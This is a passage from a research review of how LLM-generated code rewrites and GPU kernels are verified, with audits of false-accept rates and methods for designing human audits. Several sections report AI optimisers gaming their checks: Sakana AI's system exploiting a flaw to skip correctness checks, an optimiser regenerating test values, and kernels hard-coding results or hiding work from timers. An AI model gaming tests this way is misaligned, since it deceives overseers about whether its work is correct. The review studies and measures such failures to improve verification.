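*AsmEvo* (2026) relies on tests rather than a formal checker, although its title refers to "functional equivalence verification". It optimises the assembly code of GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. AsmEvo records the original kernel's outputs for a set of inputs, lets AI agents edit the assembly, and checks that the edited kernel produces matching outputs. The paper describes this as "empirical differential equivalence rather than formal verification" and limits the guarantee to the inputs and launch settings evaluated. An edit that gives wrong results only for untested array sizes would therefore pass.

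*ARGUS* uses an SMT solver to check invariants, which are statements about how data moves through a kernel, rather than to compare two programs. When a check fails, the solver returns a counterexample that identifies the thread and the data element involved. The component that selects the optimisations also learns to write the invariants, which creates a gap like the one left by a live-out set that is too small. For example, a kernel that added numbers instead of multiplying them would satisfy an invariant that only required each result to combine the right row with the right column.

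### What the missing audits imply

The next table shows the results for the systems with a formal equivalence check. A dash means the accounts discussed here give no figure.

| System | Checker and its limits | Accepted | Undecided | Human review of accepted rewrites | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souper | SMT solver; loop-free integer code | cheaper version for 935 of 15,846 Windows fragments | – | developers read hundreds; LLVM developers saw posted lists | one traced to Z3; no rate |
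| Lampo | Alive2; loop-free sequences | 26 finds reported to LLVM | – | LLVM maintainers ruled on 17 | none |
| LLM-Vectorizer | Alive2 | 38.2% | – | none mentioned in second-hand accounts | – |
| LLM-VeriOpt | Alive2; loop bound and time limit not stated | 90% | 1.5% | no audit reported | "a couple"; no rate |
| T-LLM | CBMC and a language-model judge | – | – | none mentioned in second-hand account | 33.8%, denominator unclear |

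Ye and colleagues list several more optimisers that use formal checkers in their survey. VecTrans also relies on Alive2, and CertiBlock checks six fixed families of rewrites for programs in the teaching language Scratch. AutoGate and Ares optimise hardware designs and use commercial equivalence checkers. Equifuzz found bugs in this type of product. The survey gives no false-accept figure for any of the four optimisers.

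The lack of audits is poor evidence that these systems have no false accepts. A team that treats the checker's verdict as proof has little reason to read the accepted rewrites. Fang and colleagues, for example, argue that the language model "need no longer be trusted" because an optimiser can return the original code whenever verification fails. SILO would also have looked like a success if Shypula and colleagues had published only the results of the automatic checks.

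It also does not suggest that the other systems are as unreliable as SILO. Researchers usually look at some of their system's output, if only to choose examples for a paper, and they would probably notice an error rate that high. If 29 per cent of accepted rewrites were wrong, the chance that 20 randomly chosen ones would all be correct is about 1 in 1,000. If only 2 per cent were wrong, the chance would be about 2 in 3, so a casual look would probably find no errors. Outsiders could check how often LLM-VeriOpt accepts wrong rewrites, because Fang and colleagues have published the trained models, the test functions and their reference outputs.

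## What have audits found where acceptance rests on tests?

Most learned optimisers use tests instead of a solver: they run the old and new programs on some inputs and accept the rewrite if the outputs match. GPU kernels are usually checked this way, and recent audits have covered far more of them than of formally checked rewrites.

Developers rely on tests partly because requiring exact equality would rule out many useful kernels. Graphics processors add up long lists of numbers in parallel, and changing the order of the additions changes the rounding. In 32-bit floating point, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the next number the format can hold is 16,777,218. Adding 1 twice therefore changes nothing, but adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. Both answers are acceptable, so the tests have to allow some difference.

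KernelBench, the standard benchmark in this area, asks for kernels that replace pieces of code written with PyTorch, a library for neural networks. Its usual check runs five random inputs of one fixed size. It accepts the kernel if every output *k* is close to the reference output *r*:

```
|k - r| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 × |r|
```

This rule can be far too loose. Softmax, a common operation in neural networks, turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. For a list of 10,000 numbers, the average share is 0.0001. With ordinary random inputs, no share comes near 0.01, so a kernel that returned zero everywhere would pass.

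Optimisers find gaps in tests. Ye and colleagues mention Jitskit, which generates whole software systems for a given workload. One of these systems appeared to achieve a sixfold improvement, but it did so by regenerating the test values instead of storing them.

### Sakana AI's kernel optimiser

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models to write and improve kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its graphics processors. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025), the company said its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch on common operations. Outsiders could not confirm the speedups. Sakana AI then acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check, as well as loopholes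 in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologised and promised a revised paper.

*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks. When the researchers excluded the nearly 90 tasks they considered flawed, the average fell to 1.49 times. They excluded some tasks because the outputs were all close to zero, as in a softmax example, or barely depended on the input.

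The drop doesn't show how many kernels were wrong, because most of the excluded tasks had an inefficient PyTorch version that a correct kernel could easily beat. One step in another task applied softmax to a single number, which always gives 1. The winning kernel had that 1 hard-coded and ran 124 times as fast. An equivalence checker would have correctly accepted it, because the fault was in the task.

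Lange and colleagues don't report what share of kernels the original system wrongly accepted, and later users of its kernels have had to screen them themselves. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes a comparison with Sakana AI's archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each of 59 problems, the researchers reviewed the fastest kernel listed as correct. If it exploited the benchmark or merely called PyTorch, they moved on to the next fastest.

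### The source of the 39.5 per cent figure

Ye and colleagues cite an audit that found correctness failures in 39.5 per cent of the GPU kernels that an optimisation system had accepted. The figure comes from *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026).

Shah and Shrestha started with 8,920 examples from the Dr. Kernel project, which trains models to write kernels in the language Triton. They selected 3,134 kernels for operations such as matrix multiplication and summation. They then dropped kernels without a recorded speedup, those whose inputs they could not vary, and those that failed because of the audit's own software setup, which left 2,638. The collection doesn't include correctness test results, so Shah and Shrestha treated a recorded speedup as evidence that the project had accepted a kernel.

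They put these kernels through ten automatic checks, which compared them with the PyTorch originals on extreme values, other input sizes, lower precision and repeated runs. Of the 2,638 kernels, 62.1 per cent failed at least one check. Some of these failures depend on how much rounding error one allows, so the 39.5 per cent counts only the 1,043 kernels with a failure that no tolerance could excuse:

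| Failure | Kernels |
|---|---|
| mishandles infinity or "not a number" | 868 |
| gives different outputs on repeated runs | 126 |
| does not run | 62 |
| returns memory that a later call overwrites | 25 |
| causes a GPU error during the checks | 16 |

The rows add up to 1,097 because 54 kernels have two of these faults.

NaN, or "not a number", is the value that floating-point arithmetic produces for operations such as 0/0. Suppose a kernel replaces negative numbers with zero by returning *x* if *x* > 0 and 0 otherwise. It matches PyTorch's version on ordinary numbers, but when the input is NaN, PyTorch returns NaN and the kernel returns 0, because NaN > 0 is false.

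Whether this is an error depends on what the kernel is required to do. Shah and Shrestha argue that each kernel is offered as a direct replacement for a particular PyTorch module, and that hiding a NaN turns a visible failure during training into silently corrupted data. That standard is reasonable for a general-purpose library. But if the task had allowed kernels to assume ordinary inputs, most of the 868 would be correct, just as refinement lets a compiler ignore inputs with undefined behaviour. Without this check, the figure falls from 39.5 to 8.7 per cent.

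The 8.7 per cent leaves out every error that depends on a tolerance, so it isn't the share of kernels that compute wrong numbers either. On inputs that included zeros, very large and very small numbers and long sequences, 608 kernels, or 23.6 per cent of those that could take the check, gave values outside the audit's tolerance. In another check, 18.1 per cent failed on input sizes other than the original one. A test at one size can miss errors at other sizes, just as a check with a loop bound can miss errors beyond that bound.

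Using a recorded speedup as a sign of acceptance makes little difference. When Shah and Shrestha ran KernelBench's usual check on the same kernels, it accepted 2,472 of them, of which 958 (39 per cent) had a failure that would remain at any tolerance.

They also traced by hand 31 disputed kernels, which KernelBench's check had accepted and theirs had rejected. They judged 16 to be broken and another eight to have real errors that would pass under a loose tolerance, and set aside seven as out of scope. One of the broken kernels multiplied matrices four times as fast as PyTorch by returning the same block of memory on every call, so each new result overwrote the last. The sample was spread across the types of failure, so these counts can't be scaled up to all the disputed kernels. Still, the seven set aside suggest that the 62.1 per cent includes some kernels with nothing wrong with them.

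### Six validators and 716 candidates

*KernelAudit*, which Li, Song and colleagues released in November 2026, examines validators, the programs that accept or reject generated kernels. The researchers gathered 716 candidate kernels from seven collections. The two main collections contain 241 kernels from CUDA-L1, an optimiser trained by reinforcement learning, and 229 from Sakana AI's archive. Three others contribute 178 kernels from public benchmarks. The rest are eight handwritten kernels and 60 that the researchers built to break a rule.

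All six validators compare outputs over five trials, with tolerances from 0.01 to 0.00001. Some also look for calls to existing libraries or for timing tricks. The researchers had to reconstruct two of the validators from published descriptions.

The audit passes a candidate only if it finds no violation in three areas:

- **Outputs.** The candidate has to match the reference in 16 tests. To set the tolerance, the audit runs the reference in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, finds the difference that 99 per cent of the output values stay within, and allows about four times as much.
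- **Library use.** The candidate has to do the main computation itself. If the audit suspects that a library routine does the work, it replaces the routine's result with random noise and runs the candidate again. A change in the final output shows that the candidate depends on the routine. The audit also compares the names of the programs running on the graphics processor with a list of 23,666 names from Nvidia's libraries.
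- **Timing.** The measured time has to cover all the work that produces the output.

The audit gave a conclusive result for 569 candidates, of which 172 passed and 397 failed. It was inconclusive for the other 147, in some cases because the reference was too imprecise. The next table covers the two main collections and counts only candidates that a validator accepted and the audit passed or failed.

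| Validator | Accepted and decided | Failed the audit | Evidence of forbidden library use | Evidence of wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA-Agent | 214 | 56.1% | 51.9% | 8.4% |
| KernelBench | 291 | 69.8% | 67.4% | 4.1% |
| KernelGYM | 329 | 70.8% | 66.6% | 9.1% |
| robust-kbench | 277 | 69.7% | 67.5% | 4.0% |
| DeepReinforce | 267 | 64.8% | 59.2% | 10.1% |
| MusaCoder | 231 | 59.3% | 55.0% | 8.7% |

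A candidate can show both kinds of evidence, so the last two columns overlap.

Most candidates therefore fail for reasons other than wrong answers. A kernel that calls Nvidia's library for a matrix multiplication returns the right product, and an equivalence checker would correctly accept it. It fails the audit because it was supposed to contain a new implementation. The auditors added that rule themselves, as the prompts originally used to generate the two main collections did not ban library use in general.

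The validators' overall failure rates differ mostly because the kernels they accepted came from different mixes of collections. About half of the Sakana AI kernels that each validator accepted failed the audit. Nearly all the accepted CUDA-L1 kernels failed, but CUDA-Agent accepted only 23 that the audit could decide, compared with KernelGYM's 138. CUDA-Agent may have accepted so few because it blocks many library calls while a candidate runs.

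Stricter tolerances seem to let through fewer wrong outputs. KernelBench and robust-kbench, which had the strictest tolerances for 32-bit numbers, accepted wrong outputs at about half the rate of the validators that allowed differences of 0.01. Strictness can also cause false rejections. Across all seven collections, robust-kbench rejected 21 of the 172 candidates that passed the audit, more than any other validator.

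The wrong-output figures could be too low, because the audit itself relies on tests. In a trial with 12 planted output errors, the audit's output tests caught ten. They missed a kernel that reused an old result and one that worked only for a particular input size. The audit does run some candidates several times in a row, which exposed a kernel that was right on the first call but badly wrong on the second and third.

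The audit found no timing violations, but this is weak evidence that there were none. It detected two kernels planted to tamper with the timer but missed one that kept some of its work out of the measured time.

The failure rates also depend on the undecided candidates that the validators accepted. On the main collections, the rates would be between 49.2 and 60.3 per cent if all of these candidates were sound, and between 61.5 and 75.3 per cent if all were faulty. The validators accepted between 120 and 233 of the 268 candidates in these collections that failed the audit, which gives miss rates of 44.8 to 86.9 per cent.

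### The blind human review

To check the audit's verdicts, two people independently reviewed 120 of the 716 candidates. They inspected the code and the results of fresh runs without seeing what the audit or the validators had decided. A third person settled each of the 29 disagreements by choosing one of the two reviewers' labels.

The researchers sampled separately from each combination of collection and audit verdict, for a total of 45 candidates that had passed, 45 that had failed and 30 without a decision. They sampled some groups more heavily than others. For example, the reviewers saw 26 of the 91 Sakana AI kernels that had passed but only 14 of the 107 that had failed. When scaling up the results, the researchers therefore counted each reviewed kernel as 3.5 kernels in the first group and about 7.6 in the second.

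Some verdicts changed after the sample was drawn, so the final comparison has slightly different group sizes:

| Audit's verdict | Clean, according to reviewers | Defective | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 44 | 3 | 0 |
| Fail | 13 | 40 | 1 |
| Undecided | 8 | 8 | 3 |

Where the audit reached a decision, it failed 40 of the 43 candidates that the reviewers considered defective. The weighted proportion (sensitivity) is 96 per cent. The audit did worse on clean candidates, passing 44 of 57, or 77 per cent. The weighted proportion (specificity) is only 63 per cent because failed candidates usually have larger weights than passed ones.

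The low specificity comes partly from different rules about libraries. One of the handwritten kernels spends 99.6 per cent of its GPU time in Nvidia's library, and its description says that it leaves the matrix multiplications unchanged. The human reviewers and the audit agreed on what the code does, but the reviewers allowed declared library use and called the kernel clean, while the audit failed it under a stricter rule. *KernelAudit* reports seven such policy disagreements that affect the specificity. If all seven are among the 13 clean candidates that the audit failed, the other six may be mistakes by the audit or the reviewers.

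The reviewers also found library use harder to judge than correctness. They agreed on it for 80 per cent of the candidates, but two people will agree on some cases by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

```
kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)
      = (0.80 - 0.52) / (1 - 0.52)
      = 0.58
```

The published kappa is 0.582, so the reviewers achieved a little over half of the possible improvement on chance agreement. For correctness, they agreed on 91 per cent of candidates, with a kappa of 0.74. For timing, they agreed on 97 per cent, but kappa was close to zero because both reviewers called almost every candidate honest, which makes chance agreement very high.

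Using the reviewers' labels, the researchers estimated that between 44.2 and 51.6 per cent of the accepted candidates in the main collections were defective, depending on the validator. The audit's own figures for the same candidates were 56.1 to 70.8 per cent. The human-based estimates are fairly imprecise, with 95% intervals reaching as low as 28.5 per cent for one validator and as high as 57.3 per cent for another. These intervals do not account for mistakes by the reviewers. The estimates also include undeclared library use as a defect, so they do not show how many kernels gave wrong answers.

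A second experiment tested the effect of relying on each validator to choose a kernel. For 232 tasks with five candidates each, the researchers took the first candidate that the validator accepted. This produced a kernel for between 93 and 210 tasks, depending on the validator, and human reviewers considered 15.1 to 40.5 per cent of those kernels unsafe, again counting undeclared library use. Taking only candidates that passed the audit produced kernels for 62 tasks and left the other 170 without a new one. Of the 62 kernels, one was unsafe and another had no human label, so the unsafe share was 1.6 per cent, or 3.2 per cent if the unlabelled kernel is counted as unsafe.

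### Comparing the rates

The share of kernels that fail in the same archive can range from almost none to all, depending on what counts as an error. Shah and Shrestha also audited 213 kernels from Sakana AI's archive that the company's own system had marked as correct. Every one failed at least one check, mainly because the kernels support only 32-bit numbers and the audit also tried lower precision. Without the precision checks, 43 (20.2 per cent) failed. Most of these could not handle a different input size, and only one gave wrong values on varied inputs. In *KernelAudit*, about half of the accepted kernels from the same archive failed, mostly because of their library use. The two audits drew on different parts of the archive, but that can't explain differences this large.

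SILO's human reviewers looked for rewrites that behaved differently from the original function. The closest measure in *KernelAudit* is evidence of wrong output, which appeared in 4.0 to 10.1 per cent of accepted candidates. SILO's rate was much higher, at 29 per cent, even though its rewrites had passed two solver-based checkers as well as tests.

Adding a formal checker doesn't guarantee a lower false-accept share than tests alone achieve elsewhere, but this comparison doesn't show that tests are safer than solvers. SILO was a small model trained on its checkers' mistakes, and people read every accepted improvement, whereas the kernel audit looked for wrong outputs with more tests. The programs also differ in how easy they are to test. A typical GPU kernel applies the same arithmetic to thousands of numbers, so a single random test exercises most of its code, while SILO's function for recognising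 the end of an email has a branch that random tests rarely reach.

The last table sets out what each rate measures. It includes the figure for T-LLM, whose definition is unclear.

| Source | Rate | What counts as an error | What the rate divides by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shypula and colleagues, SILO | 29% | wrong behaviour, according to human reviewers | about 260 functions with a faster rewrite that passed tests and two checkers |
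| Ye and colleagues, on T-LLM | 33.8% | false acceptance, not defined further | not stated |
| Shah and Shrestha | 62.1% | failing any of ten checks | 2,638 kernels with a recorded speedup |
| Shah and Shrestha | 39.5% | a failure that no tolerance excuses, usually mishandling NaN or infinity | the same 2,638 kernels |
| Shah and Shrestha | 8.7% | the same, without the NaN and infinity check | the same 2,638 kernels |
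| *KernelAudit* | 56.1–70.8% | failing the audit, usually over library use | 214 to 329 candidates that a validator accepted and the audit decided |
| *KernelAudit* | 4.0–10.1% | evidence of wrong output | the same candidates |
| *KernelAudit*, human-based | 44.2–51.6% | wrong output, undeclared library use or dishonest timing | the same candidates, estimated from a sample |
| *KernelAudit*, miss rate | 44.8–86.9% | acceptance by a validator despite failing the audit | 268 candidates that failed the audit |
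| *KernelAudit*, choosing kernels | 15.1–40.5% | unsafe, according to human reviewers | 93 to 210 kernels chosen with a validator |

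## How should a human audit be designed, and how far can its reviewers be trusted?

A human audit measures the false-accept share by reviewing accepted rewrites, or a sample of them. Several doubts about SILO's 29 per cent, such as which standard of equivalence Shypula and colleagues applied, have little to do with how many rewrites they read. An auditor can settle such questions with little effort before the first review.

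### Choosing the rewrites

The auditor first has to decide which rewrites the result should describe. Someone who plans to run the optimised code needs a result that covers only the rewrite the pipeline would install for each program. Someone studying a training loop like SILO's needs one that covers every accepted rewrite, because each can enter the training data. The share of false accepts can differ greatly between these two groups. Suppose a model writes ten rewrites of each function and all ten pass, but only the fastest is wrong. If the pipeline installs the fastest, the false-accept share is 10 per cent among accepted rewrites and 100 per cent among installed ones. Either share applies only to one saved copy of the model and one set of checker settings, since changing either changes which rewrites pass.

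A computer should draw the sample at random from the full list. Reviewers who pick for themselves may favour short functions, which are quicker to read and probably contain fewer errors.

For the number of reviews, *Sample size calculation for prevalence studies using Scalex and ScalaR calculators* gives the usual formula:

```
n = Z² × P × (1 - P) / d²
```

The number of reviews needed, *n*, is *Z*² × *P* × (1 − *P*) / *d*², where *P* is the share the auditor expects to find, *d* is the margin of error, and *Z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. An expected share of 30 per cent and a margin of 5 points give 1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.05², or 323 reviews. This assumes a very large population. If there are only *N* accepted rewrites, the auditor can multiply *n* by *N* / (*N* + *n*). This correction comes from *Technical specifications on harmonised monitoring of antimicrobial resistance*, a guide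 to testing farm animals and food.

| Expected share | Margin | Very large population | 2,000 accepted | 500 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | ±5 points | 323 | 278 | 197 |
| 5% | ±5 points | 73 | 71 | 64 |
| 5% | ±2 points | 457 | 372 | 239 |
| 5% | ±1 point | 1,825 | 955 | 393 |

The second row requires few reviews, but its result would be nearly useless, because 5 per cent give or take 5 points could mean no errors or one in ten. McGrath and Burke (2024), in *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events*, argue for setting the margin relative to the size of the proportion. By that standard, a margin of 1 point around 5 per cent is comparable to 6 points around 30 per cent. The first takes 1,825 reviews and the second only 225, so a good checker takes many more reviews to audit than a bad one.

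An auditor with no prior estimate of the share can assume 50 per cent, which requires the largest sample (385 reviews for a margin of 5 points), or run a small pilot. A pilot gives only a rough estimate. In an example from the handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, 4 defective items in a sample of 20 give a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 40 per cent for the defect rate.

The formula is for planning the audit, and the error rate found in the audit needs a Wilson or exact confidence interval. If 4 of 73 rewrites are wrong, the normal approximation gives an interval of 0.3 to 10.7 per cent and the Wilson method gives 2.2 to 13.3 per cent.

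### Dividing the sample into groups

Auditors can get a narrower interval from the same number of reviews if they know which rewrites are more likely to be wrong. They divide the population into groups, called strata, and sample each one separately. They must define the groups by features a program can detect before anyone reviews the code, such as a loop in the function or a branch that the rewrite deletes.

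Suppose a verifier has accepted 20,000 rewrites. The model deleted a branch in 4,000 of them, and 60 per cent of these are wrong. Among the other 16,000, the share that is wrong is 2.5 per cent. The overall false-accept share is therefore 14 per cent. The auditor can review 200 of the 20,000 rewrites.

| Method | Reviews, branch deleted | Reviews, other | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 40 | about 160 | ±4.8 points |
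| Strata in proportion to size | 40 | 160 | ±3.6 points |
| Neyman allocation | 88 | 112 | ±3.1 points |

A simple random sample might include 30 branch deletions or 50, and because branch deletions are so often wrong, the difference shifts the estimate. Fixing the number at 40 removes that source of error. Neyman allocation also makes the number of reviews in each stratum proportional to the stratum's size times √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of wrong rewrites in it, so more reviews go where the verdicts vary most. A simple random sample would need about 485 reviews for the same margin.

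The auditor then has to weight the results, because each reviewed branch deletion represents about 45 rewrites and each other reviewed rewrite represents about 143. Without weights, the 200 reviews would give a false-accept share of 28 per cent, twice the true figure.

Neyman allocation depends on a guess at the share wrong in each stratum, and a bad guess can widen the margin of error. If both strata were 14 per cent wrong, the 88–112 split would give a margin of 5.3 points, slightly wider than with no strata. Dividing the sample in proportion to stratum size carries almost no such risk, so it is the better choice without a pilot.

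Real strata can differ as sharply as the invented ones. In *KernelAudit*, human reviewers checked a sample of the Sakana AI kernels and found defects in 12 of the 14 that had failed the automatic audit and in none of the 26 that had passed.

### How well people judge equivalence

The calculations so far assume that reviewers never make mistakes. Two experiments with programmers give some idea of how often reviewers are wrong, although neither used assembly.

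The first concerns automatic repair tools, which generate patches for faulty programs. In *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, Le, Bao and colleagues (2018) recruited 35 professional developers and had five of them judge whether each of 189 such patches was semantically equivalent to the original programmers' fix. All five agreed on 118 patches (62 per cent), and a majority agreed on 187, judging 152 wrong and 35 correct.

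The people who built the repair tools had already published their own labels for these patches, which puts them in much the same position as SILO's reviewers. If the majority was right, the toolmakers correctly labelled 133 of the 152 wrong patches (87.5 per cent) and 33 of the 35 correct ones (94 per cent). They called 10 of the wrong patches correct and left nine undecided. That is fairly good for people judging their own work, but Le and colleagues warn that labels which researchers don't publish may be worse.

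The second experiment is less encouraging. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an assertion written by a language model, meaning a condition that should hold whenever the function returns. Judging an assertion resembles judging whether two programs are equivalent, because both claims cover every valid input and a single counterexample refutes either one.

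The programmers recognised 73.9 per cent of the correct assertions but only 49.0 per cent of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing. They were equally confident in both cases, at about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers found no sign that more experienced programmers did better.

One function in the experiment returns the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. The incorrect assertion compares the result with a list that keeps duplicates from the first input. For the inputs [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion requires [1, 1]. Only 10 per cent of the programmers who saw this assertion noticed that it was wrong, whereas 92 per cent of those who saw the correct one approved it.

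Differences in what participants reviewed probably explain much of the gap between the two experiments. Some of the repair tools produced crude patches, and one simply deletes suspicious statements. Kaufman and colleagues filtered out trivial assertions, and their participants spent a little over two minutes on each question. A rewrite that has passed both tests and a solver is also unlikely to contain obvious errors, so the lower figure may be the better guide to what a hurried reviewer would catch. Giving reviewers more time and letting them run the code should help. Assembly should be harder to review, because reviewers must track registers and processor flags as well as the logic.

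### What the reviewers should do

In the second experiment, programmers took 123 seconds on average to catch an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds to wrongly approve one. Kaufman and colleagues also asked ten programmers to think aloud. These programmers used counterexamples mostly to confirm existing suspicions, and seven of the 12 answers that drew on intuition were wrong.

Reviewers therefore need a written rubric that makes them look for a counterexample before they approve a rewrite. For every branch that a rewrite removes, for instance, they could write down an input that used to reach the deleted code and work out the result in both the original and the rewritten code. For `smtp_is_end`, one such input is a full stop followed by a carriage return, which immediately exposes the error.

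The rubric also has to define equivalence by stating which registers and memory count as outputs, what the function may assume about its inputs, and whether a difference beyond the checker's loop bound matters. This definition should normally follow what the function's callers need, not the checker's live-out set. Le and colleagues asked developers who had disagreed with the majority to look again at the patch they had judged. One objected to a small difference that others might ignore, and another approved a patch because its intention seemed similar to that of the original fix. A rubric that counts a rewrite as wrong if its output differs from the original's on any permitted input would have settled both cases.

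Every rejection should come with a counterexample that the auditor can run, which nearly eliminates wrongful rejections. Automatic test generators can save reviewers some of the work of finding counterexamples. In the patch experiment, two generators together exposed 51 of the 152 wrong patches, including one that the toolmakers had called correct and three that they had left undecided.

**Blinding.** Reviewers who know that a solver has approved a rewrite may defer to the solver, so the auditor should hide the verdict. Reviewers can still guess it if every rewrite in the audit was accepted. Mixing in a random sample of refused rewrites prevents this and also lets the auditor estimate false rejects. Suppose the checker in the invented example refused 60,000 rewrites, and reviewers find that 6 of a random 300 are correct. About 1,200 refused rewrites are then correct and 58,800 are wrong.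 Adding the 2,800 false accepts brings the total of wrong rewrites to about 61,600, so the miss rate is 2,800 / 61,600, or 4.5 per cent. The checker would also have refused 1,200 of 18,400 correct rewrites, or 6.5 per cent.

Reviewers should not see the model's explanation of its rewrite either. In the assertion experiment, comments did not improve accuracy overall. With incomplete comments, programmers were less accurate than with exact ones and more confident than with none.

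If one reviewer misses 51 per cent of errors, two who err independently will both miss only 26 per cent. In practice, both tend to miss the same errors. Only 10 per cent of programmers caught the assertion error, for example, so two reviewers would both miss it 81 per cent of the time.

Auditors usually report how far two reviewers agree as Cohen's kappa, which they can work out from a table of both reviewers' labels. Suppose the two judge 100 rewrites:

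| | Second reviewer: wrong | Second reviewer: equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer: wrong** | 8 | 7 |
| **First reviewer: equivalent** | 5 | 80 |

They agree on 88 rewrites. The first reviewer calls 15 per cent wrong and the second 13 per cent. If each had handed out verdicts at random in those proportions, they would still agree on most rewrites:

```
chance agreement = 0.15 × 0.13 + 0.85 × 0.87   = 0.759
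kappa            = (0.88 - 0.759) / (1 - 0.759) = 0.50
```

Pairs of developers in the patch experiment agreed with an average kappa of 0.69. A high kappa doesn't show that the reviewers are right, because two people who overlook the same errors agree perfectly.

The table also gives a rough estimate of how many errors both reviewers missed. The second reviewer caught 8 of the 15 wrong rewrites that the first had found, or 53 per cent. If the second reviewer's 13 rejections are also 53 per cent of all the wrong rewrites, the total is about 24. The two reviewers found 20 between them, so they missed about four. This assumes that all their rejections are right and that all errors are equally hard to spot. Since some errors are harder to spot than others, the number missed is probably higher.

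A third person can settle disagreements, but it helps to ask the two reviewers to look again first. Of the eight dissenting developers who replied to Le and colleagues, five switched to the majority's label without being told they were in the minority. The auditor should keep the original labels, because kappa should measure the reviewers' agreement before any discussion.

Reviewers also need to be able to answer "unknown", because otherwise they have to guess. In the patch experiment, 37 patches lacked full agreement only because at least one developer had chosen "I don't know". The auditor can show how much the unknowns matter by counting them first as correct and then as wrong. If reviewers judge 28 of 200 rewrites wrong and 10 unknown, for instance, the share of wrong rewrites lies between 14 and 19 per cent, before allowing for sampling error.

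### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Auditors can correct the result for reviewer error if they know the reviewers' sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity, *s*, is the fraction of wrong rewrites that the reviewers reject. Specificity, *c*, is the fraction of correct rewrites that they uphold.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 accepted rewrites are wrong, and the reviewers have a sensitivity of 70 per cent and a specificity of 98 per cent. They reject 70 of the wrong rewrites and 18 of the 900 correct ones, so they report a false-accept share of 8.8 per cent when the true share is 10 per cent. In general, if *p* is the true share and *r* the share that the reviewers reject,

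```
r = s × p + (1 - c) × (1 - p)
r = p × (s + c - 1) + (1 - c)
p = (r + c - 1) / (s + c - 1)
```

In the example, (0.088 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.98 − 1) gives back 10 per cent. Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to correct for imperfect medical tests, as Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*.

The correction can go in either direction, depending on the reviewers:

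| Reviewers | Sensitivity | Specificity | True share if they reject 10% | True share if they reject 29% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented: every rejection has a counterexample | 70% | 100% | 14% | 41% |
| Toolmakers judging patches | 87.5% | 94% | 5% | 28% |
| Programmers judging assertions | 49% | 74% | impossible | 13% |

One cell is impossible because reviewers with a specificity of 74 per cent would reject 26 per cent of the rewrites even if all of them were correct. Edwards and colleagues treat such results as a sign that the assumed accuracy doesn't fit the data.

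SILO's reviewers also rejected 29 per cent. If they confirmed each rejection with a counterexample, the first row applies, and the true share of incorrect rewrites could be higher than 29 per cent but not lower. It could be lower if they rejected rewrites that merely looked suspicious.

Sometimes the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, using a classifier with a sensitivity of 82.5 per cent and a specificity of 94.2 per cent. Correcting for both kinds of error raised the estimated share of flawed add-ons only from 26.1 to 26.5 per cent.

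The auditor can measure the two rates by planting rewrites already known to be correct or wrong. Rewrites with a full proof can serve as the correct ones, and rewrites that the checker refused with a working counterexample can serve as the wrong ones. However, the checker caught these planted errors, and reviewers may be worse at spotting the errors it missed. In that case, the correction is too small.

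The correction also adds uncertainty of its own. If the auditor reviews *n* rewrites and estimates sensitivity from *m* planted wrong ones and specificity from *k* planted correct ones, the variance of the corrected share is

```
r(1-r)/n + s(1-s)p²/m + c(1-c)(1-p)²/k
---------------------------------------
            (s + c - 1)²
```

When few rewrites are wrong, the last term in the numerator can dominate. Edwards and colleagues give an example in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3 per cent, tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers this to 2.4 per cent, but the standard error is 3.7 points, so the estimate is consistent with zero. About four fifths of the variance comes from estimating specificity on only 32 people without HIV. In a code audit, requiring a counterexample for every rejection brings specificity close to 100 per cent, which largely removes this term.

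The denominator shrinks as reviewers become less accurate, which widens the margin of error. For the programmers in the assertion experiment, *s* + *c* − 1 is only 0.23, so a margin of 5 points would become about 22.

When reviewers reject none of 299 rewrites, the upper limit on the true error rate is 1 per cent if they catch every error, but about 2 per cent if they catch only half. If nobody has measured their sensitivity, the limit can't be calculated. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes the same point about AI judges, that a reported error rate of zero doesn't bound the true rate without independent human data.

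### The objection that human review doesn't scale

One objection to human review is that people are too slow. Le and colleagues needed 35 developers for up to an hour each to label 189 patches, and doubted that manual labelling could keep up with the number of new repair tools. Optimisers produce far more code to review, with Alive2 accepting 3,873 changed functions from LLM-VeriOpt on the test set alone. Two reviewers spending 20 minutes each on every function would need about 2,600 hours in total, and a training run produces new rewrites at every step. Reviewers like those in the assertion experiment would still miss many of the errors.

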